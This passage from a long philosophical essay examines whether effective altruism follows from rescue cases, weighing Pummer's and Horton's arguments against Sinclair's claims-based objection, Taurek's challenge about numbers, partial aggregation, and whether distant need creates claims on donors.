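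In exchange, they get a conclusion that covers fewer gifts. Costless Aid can require a donor to prefer the better of two malaria charities. Its implications are less obvious for a donor who gives to the concert hall when she could have prevented malaria. She satisfies a lighter set of claims only if satisfying none counts as doing so. If it doesn't count, the principle forbids helping the poor inefficiently but doesn't forbid failing to help them at all, which would be awkward for effective altruists. If it does count, the principle needs some reason to treat giving to the concert hall differently from keeping the money, since neither satisfies any claims.

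### What people think about giving badly

Pummer's argument relies heavily on intuitions, so it matters whether other people share them. Caviola and Schubert (2020), in *Is it obligatory to donate effectively?*, ran five preliminary studies on the question. In their book, they describe several of the designs and report which answer most people gave, but they don't give percentages.

In one study, participants imagined receiving leaflets from two charities that protect children from malaria in different towns. One could save ten times as many children as the other with the same money. The researchers asked participants whether it would be wrong to give to neither charity and whether, if they gave, it would be wrong to choose the less effective one. Most answered no to both questions. This common view contradicts Pummer's conclusion.

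Another group read a version of the pond case in which they could save either ten drowning children or one, at no risk to themselves, but had no time to save all eleven. On average they thought they had to save somebody, and they were more inclined than the malaria group to think they had to save the larger number. Across the studies, the more strongly people thought that helping was obligatory, the more strongly they tended to think that helping *effectively* was.

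That pattern is what we would expect if people believed the Common Assumption, but we can't infer from it what they would say about Arm Donor. Saving the children in the pond was safe and required little sacrifice. Pummer needs a case in which helping requires so much sacrifice that it is optional, but people still think the choice of whom to help is not up to them. Helping is optional in the malaria case, as Pummer's argument requires, but that is the charity case whose verdict is in dispute.

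Caviola and Schubert found two exceptions to people's tolerance of ineffective giving. In one, the more effective option helped everyone the less effective option helped, and others besides. Most participants thought it wrong to choose the less effective option, which fits Parfit's verdict about the man's two arms. Schubert and Caviola explain this by an aversion to waste, since nobody loses out if the helper does more. They think people resist the same judgment in the malaria case because choosing one town means turning away the children in the other.

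People also care about donors' feelings towards causes. Schubert and Caviola describe experiments in which Jonathan Berman and colleagues (2018) told participants that evaluators rated arthritis research most effective, heart disease research second and cancer research least effective. Most people still said that they would give to cancer research. Most also thought that a fictional donor called Mary should choose the charity that spoke to her heart over the one that did more good, but that the president of a medical research centre should put arthritis first. Mary's case is not a fair test of the weak principle, because she would lose something by giving up the cause she cared about. Ignorance does not fully explain why people give to less effective charities either. In a study that Schubert describes, people who learned that the best charity was 100 times as effective as an average one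 still gave the average charity about $30 out of $100.

The other exception bears more directly on the step from rescue cases to charitable giving. Participants were stricter about effectiveness when nobody else could help. In Arm Donor, only the bystander can stop the trains, whereas millions of people could give to charity. Perhaps people think this difference entitles donors to be less careful.

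We can check by adding people to Arm Donor. Suppose forty others are standing beside the tracks, and any of them could stop a train with an arm, but none of them will. It still seems wrong for the bystander to lose her arm saving the one instead of the hundred, because nobody else will save the hundred. So the presence of other people who could help may change how responsible people feel without changing what they should do. But if one of the forty were already reaching towards track B, the bystander should save the one, just as a donor should choose the second-best charity if other people are about to give the best one all the money it can use.

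## Sinclair's objection: claims to be helped and optional benefits

Sinclair agrees with Pummer and Horton about the rescues. In *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?*, he grants that a person may refuse a large sacrifice even when lives depend on it. He also grants that if she saves anyone, she must not leave someone else to die whom she could have saved without further sacrifice. So he accepts that people can be free to decide whether to help but not whom to help. But he denies that this obliges donors to give where their money does the most good.

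Sinclair argues that two very different views of morality each explain the verdict on the rescues, but that only one implies the conclusion about charity. Someone who holds the other view can agree with Pummer about the trains and still think that many donors may choose the less effective gift.

Horton's example shows this more clearly than Pummer's. A building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can stay away, lose both arms saving one child, or lose both arms saving both. It seems that she may stay away but may not save just one, and we need to explain why saving just one would be wrong.

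### Two explanations of the same verdict

One answer starts from a general duty to do the most good. This duty doesn't allow an agent to kill one person to save two, and it doesn't apply when fulfilling it would require too great a sacrifice. Losing both arms is too great a sacrifice, so the passer-by may save neither child. But if she is going to lose her arms whether she saves one child or two, the loss doesn't excuse her from saving both, so the general duty applies again.

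Sinclair calls such views half-hearted non-consequentialism. They keep the consequentialist's starting point, that people should do the most good, and add exceptions.

Pummer's article fits the description closely. He distinguishes his view from what he calls "consequentialism-plus-constraints" by adding options based on cost. He argues that a passer-by must save a drowning child when doing so would only muddy his shoes, because such a small cost creates no option, and so "it is wrong not to do what's best". He could have written that it is wrong to let the child drown. Both phrases describe the same act, but his refers to the best outcome instead of the child. He also assumes, for simplicity, that the main impartial reasons for giving to charity come from benevolence and not from justice.

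The other answer relies on claims people have on one another rather than on a duty to do the most good. People owe it to one another to keep their promises, to refrain from harm and to help those in serious danger, so each of the two children has a claim to the passer-by's help. Anyone who fails to honour a claim needs a justification. If the passer-by stays away, she has one, because she would have lost both arms by helping. If she saves only one child, she needs a justification for leaving the other, and the loss of her arms isn't one, because she would have lost them whether she saved one child or both.

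This is the explanation open to thoroughgoing non-consequentialists, who build morality from duties and claims and don't think people need an excuse whenever they do less good than they could. Suppose a woman watches television on an evening when she could have volunteered at a food bank. On the half-hearted view, she needs an excuse, though she may well have one, since giving up evening after evening is a real sacrifice. On the thoroughgoing view, she needs an excuse only if somebody had a claim on her evening.

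We can write the two views as rules, leaving out some detail:

- On the half-hearted view, an act is wrong if another available act would do more good, unless the better act would breach a constraint or would cost the agent enough extra to excuse her.
- On the thoroughgoing view, failing to help is wrong if it leaves unmet a claim that another available act would have met, unless the agent has an adequate justification, such as the extra cost of meeting it or the competing claims of other people.

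Both rules permit the passer-by to stay away or to save both children, but forbid her to save just one. Because they agree about every option she has, we can't use her case to decide which rule is correct.

### When nobody is in danger

The two rules give different verdicts when nobody is in danger. Suppose a man may keep $5,000, spend it on a summer in Italy for a well-off student, or spend it on a summer there for that student and an equally well-off friend, who would share a cheaper flat. Under the half-hearted rule, he may keep the money but acts wrongly if he pays for only one student, just as the passer-by acts wrongly if she saves only one child. Under the thoroughgoing rule, he may do any of the three, because neither student has a claim on him for a summer in Italy.

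Such a summer is a pure benefit, a gain to someone not threatened with serious harm. Sinclair thinks that someone who fails to satisfy a claim must be able to justify herself, but someone who fails to provide a larger pure benefit needn't, even if providing it would have required no greater sacrifice.

Sinclair's 2024 article offers an account of why danger should make this difference, which ties moral requirements to blame. On his view, someone had a requiring reason to do otherwise if, and only if, we would blame him unless he could justify what he did. If a conductor brings in the whole orchestra at the start of Siegfried's funeral march and a listener has a heart attack, the conductor caused it, but nobody expects him to justify himself.

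A person who lets a child drown in front of her, when she could easily prevent it, seems to treat the child's life as if it hardly mattered, so we expect an explanation. But a stranger who doesn't benefit someone already doing fine hasn't normally shown such disregard, even when the benefit would have been quite big. Sinclair adds that Pummer noticed a similar difference in his 2023 book, *The Rules of Rescue*: chances to prevent serious harm seem much better able to create requiring reasons than chances to provide pure benefits.

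This is plausible when helping requires a sacrifice, but less so when it doesn't. For example, a woman arrives at a concert with a spare ticket that she can't return or sell. A well-off stranger at the door would love to use it, and the woman would lose nothing by giving it away, but she keeps it and goes in. She acts wrongly under the half-hearted rule but not under the thoroughgoing rule, which may therefore seem too lenient.

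Sinclair can reply that ignoring a reason is sometimes unreasonable or morally unattractive without being wrong. We can call the woman mean, and think worse of her, without believing that she wronged the stranger. This reply gets harder to accept as the benefit grows. If she could double a contented stranger's happiness for the rest of his life by nodding, and didn't bother, "mean" would sound too weak. Sinclair says only that failing to provide a pure benefit doesn't *normally* call for justification, so he could treat this case as an exception, but he would then have to explain the exceptions.

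Still, a defender of effective altruism who relies on the ticket case has changed the argument. The rescue cases were persuasive because almost everybody is confident that it is wrong to lose both arms and leave a child to die for no reason. People are much less sure about the ticket case, which is the one that bears on museums and summers in Italy.

### Where the inference to charity fails

Pummer moved from an arm to $1,000 by asking whether money is morally special. His test was whether someone may use her money to save one stranger when she could save a hundred. Sinclair can agree that she may not. Replacing the arm with money doesn't change whose lives are at stake, so the claims explanation still applies. The difference that matters to Sinclair is between people who would die or go blind without a charity's help and people who would merely have a less enjoyable year.

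Pummer's way of accommodating doubters hides the same difference. He let them replace one life and a hundred lives with one unit of good and a hundred units. A half-hearted non-consequentialist would think this is enough information to say whether stopping the first train is wrong, but a thoroughgoing one would first have to ask what the units are.

Sinclair concludes that Pummer's and Horton's inferences fail, and that arguments of this sort are unlikely to work as a defence of effective altruism. The two explanations make it fairly easy to see why. If a defender keeps to cases like rescue, her conclusion covers only people who have claims to be helped. To reach a conclusion about every kind of good, she has to assume a general duty to do the most good, but the rescue cases don't support that duty over the rival explanation, and readers who already accept it hardly need them.

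Sinclair can block the inference without proving the thoroughgoing view true, as long as that view is a serious rival that explains the same cases. A defender of the inference can reply that the half-hearted explanation is better, for instance because a single duty covers the pond, the trains and the ticket. That is a fair reply, but it requires arguing about moral theory, which the appeal to examples was supposed to make unnecessary.

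The half-hearted explanation also runs into trouble with small pleasures. Suppose $5,000 could either save one person's life or let ten million people watch a short film that each would slightly enjoy. If small pleasures add up, then with enough viewers the film has the better outcome, and the half-hearted rule *forbids* a donor to save the life if the two gifts would cost her the same. A defender can deny that pleasures add up, and Pummer leaves open what the good consists in. But the defender would then be adding to her account of the good a division between serious harms and minor pleasures, which the thoroughgoing view already has. Sinclair makes the related point that however many people would get some minor pleasure from a killing, their pleasure can't begin to justify it.

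A default of doing the most good has some plausibility in special circumstances. McMahan suggests that some of the fortune of Leona Helmsley, an American hotel owner, may morally have belonged to nobody. He thinks that when nobody has a claim to a resource, the default assumption is that it ought to go where it does the most good, perhaps with some priority for the worst off. He treats separately the money that was morally hers to control. A thoroughgoing non-consequentialist could accept this default for unowned money, since nobody has a right to direct it elsewhere, and still reject it for a donor's own savings.

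Other critics reject the inference but keep the idea that options come from cost. In her doctoral thesis, *Doing Less Than Best* (2023), Emma Curran rejects Horton's and Pummer's arguments and argues that costs to the agent can justify doing less than the best in far more decisions than people currently believe. Curran keeps the default and widens the exceptions to it, whereas Sinclair questions the default itself.

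### The obligation that survives

Sinclair's view still includes a conditional obligation. Anyone who makes a sacrifice to meet one person's claim must also meet every other claim that the same sacrifice would meet. Suppose $1,000 will pay for one woman's eye surgery at one clinic, or for both hers and her neighbour's at another. A donor who is willing to give the $1,000 must choose the second clinic, because she can't tell the neighbour that the money was too much to ask.

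Sinclair's obligation is too narrow to establish effective altruism, for two reasons. First, it applies only when people have claims at stake, and effective altruism isn't limited in that way. The obligation gives no guidance to a donor choosing between two orchestras, for example. Second, even when it requires the same choice as effective altruism, it does so because of what particular people can demand of the donor. That reason doesn't apply to good that nobody can demand, such as bringing more happy people into existence. Pummer was also willing to set such good aside, but some effective altruists care a great deal about how many people will live good lives in the distant future.

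Suppose a woman has $50,000, a sum large enough that she is not obliged to give it away. She could spend it on malaria nets that would prevent ten deaths, on training a guide dog for one blind person, on a painting for a museum, or on a scholarship for a student whose parents could easily pay the fees. She cares equally about all four, so no gift would be a greater sacrifice than another. The gifts are listed from the one that does the most good to the one that does the least.

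We will assume for now that children thousands of miles away have claims on her, though Sinclair came to doubt this in 2024. Both rules compare an act with its alternatives, so each row gives the option she takes and one she passes up.

| What she does | What she could have done | Half-hearted view | Thoroughgoing view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the money | Malaria nets | Permissible, because of the cost | Permissible, because of the cost |
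| Guide dog | Malaria nets | Wrong | Wrong, if ten people's claims to life outweigh one person's claim to a dog |
| Museum | Malaria nets | Wrong | Depends on what triggers the obligation |
| Scholarship | Museum | Wrong | Permissible |
| Malaria nets | Any other gift | Permissible | Permissible |

The two views disagree most clearly in the scholarship row. If the museum and the scholarship are her only alternatives to keeping the money, nobody has a claim to either, and on Sinclair's view she may do as she likes. On the half-hearted view, she does wrong if she helps a student when she could have pleased more people with a painting. Sinclair's view seems much closer here to what people ordinarily think about gifts.

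The guide dog is harder to classify. A blind person isn't about to suffer a new harm, but blindness is a serious disadvantage and the dog would relieve part of it, so it would be odd to put the dog in the same class as a summer in Italy. If the blind person has a claim to be helped, it conflicts with the claims of the ten children, since no gift will help everybody. In the more familiar comparison, Crisp and Pummer describe each trachoma patient as gaining at least as much as the person who gets the dog. That makes it easy to judge which of two individual claims is stronger, but it doesn't settle whether a donor must satisfy the larger number of claims.

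The museum row causes the most trouble, as a gift to a concert hall did for Costless Aid. Sinclair's surviving obligation applies to someone who makes a sacrifice *to meet a claim*. A woman who buys a painting for a museum hasn't done that, so she seemingly may give to the museum although the same money could have saved ten lives. But then she is in a better moral position than a woman who gives the same sum for a guide dog, even though the guide dog donor has met one of the eleven claims and the museum donor has met none. McMahan complained about this oddity in Pummer's view, and it is worse here, because Sinclair's obligation would penalise donors for starting to help the people who need help most.

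The thoroughgoing view need not lead there. On that view, saving only one child is wrong because the passer-by can't justify leaving the second by pointing to a loss she was going to suffer anyway. Likewise, the woman who buys the painting can't justify failing to save the ten children by pointing to the $50,000 cost, because she spent $50,000 regardless and has said that she doesn't mind which gift she makes. If that explanation is right, giving to the museum is wrong for the same reason.

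That reading is more faithful to the reasoning about claims, and it brings the thoroughgoing view much closer to effective altruism in practice. Donors can almost always give to malaria nets or something like them. So if people at risk of malaria have claims on a donor who is indifferent between causes, she must almost always help people with claims. She will rarely face a choice where only pure benefits are at stake, such as the one in the scholarship row. Real museum donors usually aren't indifferent, though. They love the museum, and not giving to it would be a sacrifice that might justify their choice.

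### Objections from the side of claims

Some objections accept that claims are the right place to start and fault what Sinclair does with them.

Sinclair thinks that the passer-by in Horton's case has a prima facie obligation to save both children, meaning one that holds unless something outweighs it. A critic could reply that she owes help to each child separately, not to the pair. On this account, she begins with a duty to save one of them, which the loss of her arms outweighs. Once she has saved that child and lost her arms, she acquires a further duty to save the other, and nothing outweighs it because saving the other requires no further sacrifice. This account seems to take the idea that each person counts separately more seriously than a single duty to save both does.

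However, this argument depends on the rescues happening one after the other. Suppose instead that the passer-by has two buttons, and she will lose both arms whichever she presses. One button saves Anna, and the other saves Anna and Ben. Anna is never safe while Ben can still be rescued at no further sacrifice, but it still seems wrong to press the button that saves only Anna. Donors are usually in this position, since they choose a charity before they pay.

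Sinclair can explain the button case without appealing to duties to pairs. Anna and Ben each have a claim to be saved. If the passer-by presses Anna's button, Ben's claim goes unmet, and she cannot justify that to him. Her obligation to save both if she saves either is what the two claims amount to when one act can satisfy both and requires no greater sacrifice than satisfying one. So the critic has a point about how to describe the duty, but the verdict and its explanation still hold.

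If the passer-by won't press the button for both, and pressing Anna's button is wrong while pressing nothing is permissible, it seems that the passer-by ought to press nothing. Anna could reasonably ask why she should die because of Ben's claim when her death does him no good. This is the all or nothing problem again, and the distinction between claims and pure benefits doesn't solve it.

Sinclair's view limits where the problem arises. It implies that a donor who chooses the smaller of two pure benefits doesn't act wrongly, so nobody has to explain how she could do better by giving nothing. On the half-hearted view, the problem arises for museums and scholarships as well as for rescues. Both sides accept the verdicts about the two children that create the problem, so the problem gives nobody a reason to prefer the half-hearted explanation.

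The most damaging reply is that defenders can give up the general duty and keep most of their conclusions. Pummer had already let readers limit his principle to helping and protecting existing people who are not very well off, a restriction he thought "would create no special obstacles" for his argument. His main claim was only that ineffective giving is wrong in *many* cases, and his leading examples concern blindness, which most people would count as a serious harm. That claim can still be true if the argument doesn't apply to museums.

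Costless Aid goes further in the same direction because Horton and Pummer state it in terms of claims, requiring that a sacrifice go to the weightiest set of claims it could satisfy. This is close to the obligation that Sinclair accepts, and it applies to choices between malaria charities, where effective altruists have some of their best evidence. If Costless Aid holds, the practical loss from Sinclair's objection is fairly small, though still a loss to anyone who hoped to show that people must do the most good of every kind.

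But Costless Aid assumes that different people's claims add up, and Horton's case of the two children doesn't support this. The passer-by who saves both children satisfies every claim, so she never has to decide whether two claims together outweigh one. In Arm Donor, the stranger on track A is not among the hundred people on track B, so somebody's claim goes unmet whichever train the bystander stops. The same is true of nearly every choice between charities. Sinclair objects that Pummer and Horton treat these conflicts like the choice between saving one child and saving both, and so neglect the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. Each of the hundred has a claim to life, but none has a stronger claim than the stranger. Horton and Pummer therefore need to show that claims can be added together before they can call the hundred's claims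 the "weightier set".

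## Numbers: choosing between different people in need

Arm Donor and nearly every choice between charities are conflict cases, in which the larger group does not include the people one could help instead. Horton's collapsing building is a no-conflict case, because a passer-by who saves both children also saves whichever child she would have saved alone.

People's firmest convictions about rescue come from no-conflict cases, where those convictions are easy to explain. If the passer-by saves Anna and leaves Ben, Ben dies and nobody is better off. In Arm Donor, the stranger on track A dies if the bystander saves the hundred, so saving the stranger benefits someone whom the other rescue would not. Saving him still seems wrong, but the explanation has to be different. Caviola and Schubert's participants also drew this distinction, and judged waste more strictly than the choice between two towns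 with malaria.

In *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?*, Sinclair accuses Pummer and Horton of neglecting the separateness of persons. It makes sense to put up with a dentist's drill now to avoid toothache later, because the same person suffers and benefits. That justification is missing when one person suffers and others benefit, a point John Rawls made famous as an objection to utilitarianism. If Sinclair's charge is fair, a rescuer who must not let anyone die needlessly may still be free to choose whom to save when somebody will die either way.

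### Taurek's challenge

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagined owning a supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it to survive, and five others each need only a fifth of it. Most people think that, other things equal, the owner must save the five. Taurek disagreed. He began by supposing that the one person is David, a friend of the owner, and his argument goes roughly as follows.

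1. If the drug belonged to David, he could use it to save himself without wronging any of the five.
2. If a person may spare himself a loss instead of sparing someone else a loss, then anyone who has no special obligations may make the same choice on his behalf.
3. So the owner may give the drug to David.
4. If the owner had a duty to save the five, merely liking David could not cancel it. An army doctor who has to treat five soldiers may not give their medicine to a friend.
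5. So the owner has no duty to save the five, whether or not he knows David.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, restated the argument with a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another stranger's arm. If the second stranger may keep his arm, then by line 2 everyone else may save the arm and let the first stranger die. Taurek accepted this. Parfit asked whether anything about the second stranger could give him a permission that the rest of us lack. An obvious candidate is that he would be the one to lose the arm. Anyone who thinks, as Pummer does, that options come from cost to the agent should therefore reject line 2.

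The other half of Taurek's case is harder to answer. He asked what it means to say that five deaths are worse than one, and for whom they are worse. They are not worse for David, and none of the five loses more because the other four die too. If six equally valuable objects were in a fire, he would save five from one room rather than one from another, because the five together are worth more to him. But he cared about people because of what each stood to lose, and no one stands to lose five lives. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. If he had no favourite among the six people, he would toss a coin to give each an equal chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

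Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, objected to the division between a loss *to* a person and the loss *of* a person. Taurek had assumed that caring about the second would mean treating people like objects. Sanders argued that numbers are always relevant and sometimes decisive. It seems possible to grieve for five people as irreplaceable individuals and still think that more has gone wrong than if one had died. Someone who saves the five can do so without regretting the sixth person's death any less, whereas people don't regret swapping one banknote for five.

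Taurek accepted that numbers can matter when people share a resource. In his example, a coastguard captain can sail to the north of a volcanic island, where many people are waiting, or to the south, where there are few. He ought to go north if the islanders paid for the ship together before any of them knew where they would be, because a policy of going to the larger group gave each of them the best chance of rescue. This justification disappears if the southerners always knew they would be in the smaller group. Taurek then imagined the islanders sending their ship to help poorer neighbours who own no share in it, and doubted that going to the more crowded end would show equal concern for everyone there.

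That last case is much like giving to charity. The children in Caviola and Schubert's two towns have not pooled their money, and they know which town they live in. On Taurek's view, a donor who cared equally about both towns could toss a coin, and one who happened to prefer the children in the smaller group could help them instead.

### A third person and a finger

Philosophers who start from individual claims, the best known of whom are Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon, have tried to show that numbers count even if we don't add up people's losses. Suppose a rescuer can save either A or B, whose claims are equally strong, so she tosses a coin. Now suppose C is with B, so that she can save either A alone or both B and C. If she still tosses a coin, C can complain that his life made no difference to her decision. On this argument, B's claim balances A's, and C's additional claim means that she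 should save B and C.

The argument assumes that anything added to one side of an even choice must settle it, but often it doesn't. Someone torn between two careers will usually still be torn if one pays an extra $100 a year. Suppose the rescuer can save either A's life, or B's life and C's finger. C could make the same complaint about his finger, but it seems harsh to tell A that he has lost his chance of living because of a finger. Anyone who thinks C's life should settle the choice but his finger needn't has to explain the difference.

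Pummer offers an explanation in chapter 2 of *The Rules of Rescue*. He holds that requiring reasons add up across people, so the reasons to save each of two strangers together defeat the reason to save a third. But each person in danger also gives the rescuer an *individualist* permitting reason, which comes from that one person's plight and helps make it permissible to save her. C's life adds enough to the requiring reasons on B's side to outweigh A's permitting reason, but C's finger does not.

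Suppose, for illustration, that each life supplies a requiring reason of 1 and a permitting reason of 0.5, and that a finger supplies a requiring reason of 0.01. Saving a group is permissible if its requiring and permitting reasons add up to at least the requiring reasons for saving the other group. Saving A's life instead of B's and C's lives is therefore wrong, because 1.5 is less than 2. Saving A's life instead of B's life and C's finger is permissible, because 1.5 is more than 1.01.

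The numbers cause a problem when the rescuer can save either 100 people or 101 different people. If permitting reasons add up, there are 50 units of them for saving the hundred, which brings the total in favour of saving them to 150, well above the 101 for saving the others. If permitting reasons do not add up, they provide only half a unit to weigh against the extra life, and saving the hundred is as wrong as saving one person instead of two.

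| Smaller group | Larger group | Saving the smaller group, if permitting reasons add up | Saving the smaller group, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 life | 2 lives | Wrong (1.5 against 2) | Wrong (1.5 against 2) |
| 1 life | 1 life and a finger | Permissible (1.5 against 1.01) | Permissible (1.5 against 1.01) |
| 100 lives | 101 lives | Permissible (150 against 101) | Wrong (100.5 against 101) |
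| 100 lives | 200 lives | Wrong (150 against 200) | Wrong (100.5 against 200) |

Both answers about the hundred are hard to accept. If permitting reasons add up at this rate, a rescuer may also save 1,000 people instead of 1,400 others. If they don't, she must save 1,000,001 people rather than a million others and may not toss a coin to decide. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Rob Lawlor thinks that numbers count, but that tossing a coin has a moral value of its own, which may outweigh saving one more person when the groups are that large and that close in size.

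Pummer's qualified principle avoids the dispute. It holds that, other things equal, it is wrong to save the smaller number when the other group is at least twice as large. As long as each person's permitting reason is weaker than the requiring reason to save her, it makes no difference whether the permitting reasons add up, because even their sum would be too weak to justify saving the smaller group. The principle covers one against two, Arm Donor and the two towns, but not 100 against 101 or the finger case. It also just covers the donor whose $6,000 could save one life at one charity or two at another, a case that Pummer's 2016 argument did not need to settle.

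This partly answers Sinclair's charge, because it treats two kinds of case differently. Suppose the 101 people include the hundred. The hundred people's permitting reasons then support both rescues equally, so they cannot excuse leaving the last person to die, and saving only the hundred is wrong. In the conflict version, saving only the hundred may be permissible. But Pummer still has to assume that requiring reasons add up, which Taurek denied. In 2024, Sinclair called this premise crucial to defending effective altruism, as opposed to a version "more sanguine about inefficient helping", though he directed his own criticism elsewhere.

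### Many small benefits and one life

In the cases so far, everyone has faced the same loss, except the person whose finger was at stake. Charities also differ in how much they help each person, so a donor needs to know whether small benefits to many people can together outweigh saving a life.

On full aggregation, harms and benefits of every size add up across people, and enough small ones will outweigh any large one. Clark and Pummer, in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, discuss an example by the philosopher Larry Temkin. Uhuru sees a child drowning in a reservoir. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer severe brain damage. If she dives straight in, the watch battery will slightly pollute the water that a million people drink. If the brain damage is a burden of 10,000 units and the pollution is a burden of 1 unit for each drinker, the drinkers' burdens add up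 to a million units, so on full aggregation the outcome is better if she stops to take off the watch. For the same reason, if enough people watched the short film, a donor would do more good by paying for it than by saving a life.

According to partial aggregation, harms add up only if each is serious enough compared with what the worst-off person on the other side would suffer. A thousand people going blind might outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could. So Uhuru should dive in, and the donor must save the life however many people would have enjoyed the alternative. This view fits most people's judgments much better, and it lets numbers count in choosing between malaria and trachoma, whose harms are roughly comparable in seriousness.

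Partial aggregation runs into trouble when many people face the same choice. Suppose 30,000 people stand at the reservoir, each with a drowning child in front of them, and all of them dive in, ignoring the tiny harm that each dive does to each drinker. Each of the million drinkers then bears a burden of 30,000 units, three times what each child would have suffered. Donors also act separately, so a rule of disregarding small effects could go wrong in a similar way.

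Clark and Pummer give another argument against giving concentrated losses special weight when we rank outcomes. Ten people have well-being levels from 1 to 10. A change would raise nine of them by 2 units each and drop the best-off person from 10 to 2. Someone concerned mainly with concentrated losses will oppose it. But afterwards the levels run from 2 to 11, so every position, from worst-off to best-off, is 1 unit higher than before. If it doesn't matter who occupies which position, the change is an improvement. Clark and Pummer note that this argument concerns only which outcome is better, and is compatible with moral principles that do take account of who loses what. It therefore doesn't rebut Sinclair, who doubts that a better outcome is enough to require anything.

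Clark and Pummer point out that effective altruists do not have to accept full aggregation. They could hold, for instance, that no number of licks of a lollipop is as good as one flourishing life. Pummer wants numbers to count without full aggregation, but individualist permitting reasons alone can't achieve this. They would only make it permissible to save one person's life instead of curing a billion headaches, and most people think it is *required*. So he also needs requiring reasons to add up only partially.

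*Aggregation and Permitting Reasons*, a commentary on the book, concludes that reconciling the two ideas will take more work than Pummer suggests, and that he has yet to establish that individualist permitting reasons are plausible. For example, if a finger is too minor to count against a life, partial aggregation already makes the choice between A and B an even one, which leaves nothing for the permitting reason to explain. The case for such reasons then depends on choices like 100 against 101, where they help only if they add up, and it is not obvious why reasons that belong to individuals should add up.

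### How much of the obligation is left

If Taurek was right, the conditional obligation of effective altruism would cover only no-conflict choices, such as the one between the two eye clinics. Donors seldom face such choices, and a donor who preferred the guide dog to the trachoma surgery would do nothing wrong.

If numbers count at least when one group is twice the size of the other, much more of the conditional obligation survives. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023), Pummer argues directly that because it is wrong to save fewer people "in a range of cases", it is also wrong in a range of cases to choose a less cost-effective charity, even when giving to neither is permissible. Experts estimate that the best global poverty charities do about 100 times as much good as typical ones, so many gifts fall well inside that range. But the obligation no longer requires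 donors to give where the gift does the most good. A donor may perhaps choose a charity that saves two lives for every three the best one would save, but not one that does far less. This makes little difference in practice, since estimates of cost-effectiveness are rarely accurate enough to separate charities that close together.

Partial aggregation also changes what the conditional obligation requires. If one charity saves lives and another gives a huge number of people a slight benefit, the donor must choose the first even if the second produces a greater total benefit.

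All this assumes that two strangers' lives together can have a stronger moral claim on us than one stranger's life. Neither the argument about C's complaint nor Pummer's account of reasons will persuade someone who sincerely denies this. But few people deny it when comparing a hundred lives with one, and a defender of the conditional obligation can reasonably start from that judgment.

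## Whether distant need creates a claim on donors

On Sinclair's view, the woman who spends her $50,000 on a guide dog does wrong only if the ten children she could have protected from malaria have claims on her. It isn't obvious that a child has a claim on every person in the world who could send money. If distant strangers have no such claims, it can still be wrong to save one person on the tracks instead of a hundred, but we can't infer from this that it is wrong to give to a less effective charity.

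In *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer argues that distant need does give us requiring reasons to help strangers, and that such reasons are everywhere. Millions of people live in life-threatening poverty, and their lives matter as much as the life of the child in Singer's pond, so anyone who can help them has the same sort of reason to act as the man beside the pond. Because of a permitting reason, that person may not be required to help on a given occasion, but the requiring reason is always there.

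A requiring reason isn't quite the same as a claim. Pummer (2025), in *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, holds that it would be wrong to let a stranger die when saving him had no downside, even if he had no right to be saved. But both notions raise the question of whether someone's need and a donor's power to relieve it are enough to bind a donor who has never encountered him.

### The hiker's phone

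Pummer defends the premise by changing one feature of a rescue at a time, a method he takes from the philosopher Peter Unger. In his main example, a hiker in a foreign country sees a red dot on a digital map, marking an emergency. She taps it and learns that a boulder is hurtling towards a stranger on the far side of a tall brick wall. She can't reach him, but if she pays a sum by phone, a bulldozer will move in front of the boulder and save him. Many other people could also pay, but she is certain that none of them will.

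Pummer argues that if the hiker must pay when the stranger is ten feet away, she must pay the same sum when he is 1,000 miles away. He thinks it also makes no difference whether the dot opens a live video of the stranger screaming, whether anyone else could help, or whether an injustice put the stranger in danger. People often cite these features to explain why the pond differs from charity. The exceptions he allows concern risk. A reason to save someone weakens as the chance of failure grows, and how the risk of failure is spread among the people in danger can matter.

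Muñoz, in a review of *The Rules of Rescue*, finds this case against distance and vividness powerful. Violetta Igneski's review is more critical and raises a choice from the book that is harder to accept. Someone has $6,000, which she can spend saving one person from drowning in a pond or give to a malaria charity that saves a life for every $3,000. On Pummer's view, other things equal, she must give to the charity and let the person in front of her drown. Igneski disagrees and expects many readers to do the same.

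If closeness and similar features made no moral difference, choosing between one person in a nearby pond and two distant people should be as easy as choosing between a pond with one person in it and a pond with two. Unger would explain the difficulty by saying that the person in the nearby pond is more conspicuous, which has a strong psychological effect but no moral importance. Alternatively, several features may matter in combination although none matters alone, and a test that changes one at a time would miss that.

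In his 2025 article, Pummer imagines a person drowning thousands of miles away, out of sight. Governments have the main responsibility for saving him, and many other people could do it, but none of them will. Pressing a button would put a life buoy within his reach. It still seems wrong not to press it, even at a significant cost. If a long series of such buttons came along, each drowning person would be a separate source of moral pressure, and Pummer concludes that donors are under this sort of pressure all the time.

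### Engagement and recognition failure

Sinclair agrees that none of these features makes the moral difference on its own, but he thinks they matter as evidence. When a person is close by, visible, or talking to us, we have good reason to think we have taken in what is happening to him, which Sinclair calls engagement with the person's plight. Someone who is engaged and still doesn't help seems guilty of the same sort of wrong as a man who leaves the child in the pond. Without engagement, that charge is much harder to make.

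Engagement doesn't require physical closeness. George, in New York, calls a wrong number and gets talking to Roman, who is at home in Massachusetts. During the call Roman suffers a ruptured aneurysm and starts to lose consciousness. If George doesn't call an ambulance or otherwise help, he acts as badly as the man at the pond, though he is in another state and has never seen Roman.

Closeness doesn't guarantee engagement either. Suppose a woman is cycling to work along a river where a five-year-old is about to fall in. He slipped out through the faulty gate of a nearby school, which has been unjustly underfunded for years. She would notice him if she were on the lookout, but she isn't, and she rides past. She may be the only person who could save him, and injustice helped to put him there, but Sinclair still thinks she hasn't done what the man at the pond does.

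Sinclair explains these verdicts by the link he draws between requiring reasons and blame. We are morally required to show people a minimum of concern, but not to love them or do them favours. Where somebody's life is at stake, he calls falling below this minimum "recognition failure", which amounts to refusing a person basic recognition or solidarity.

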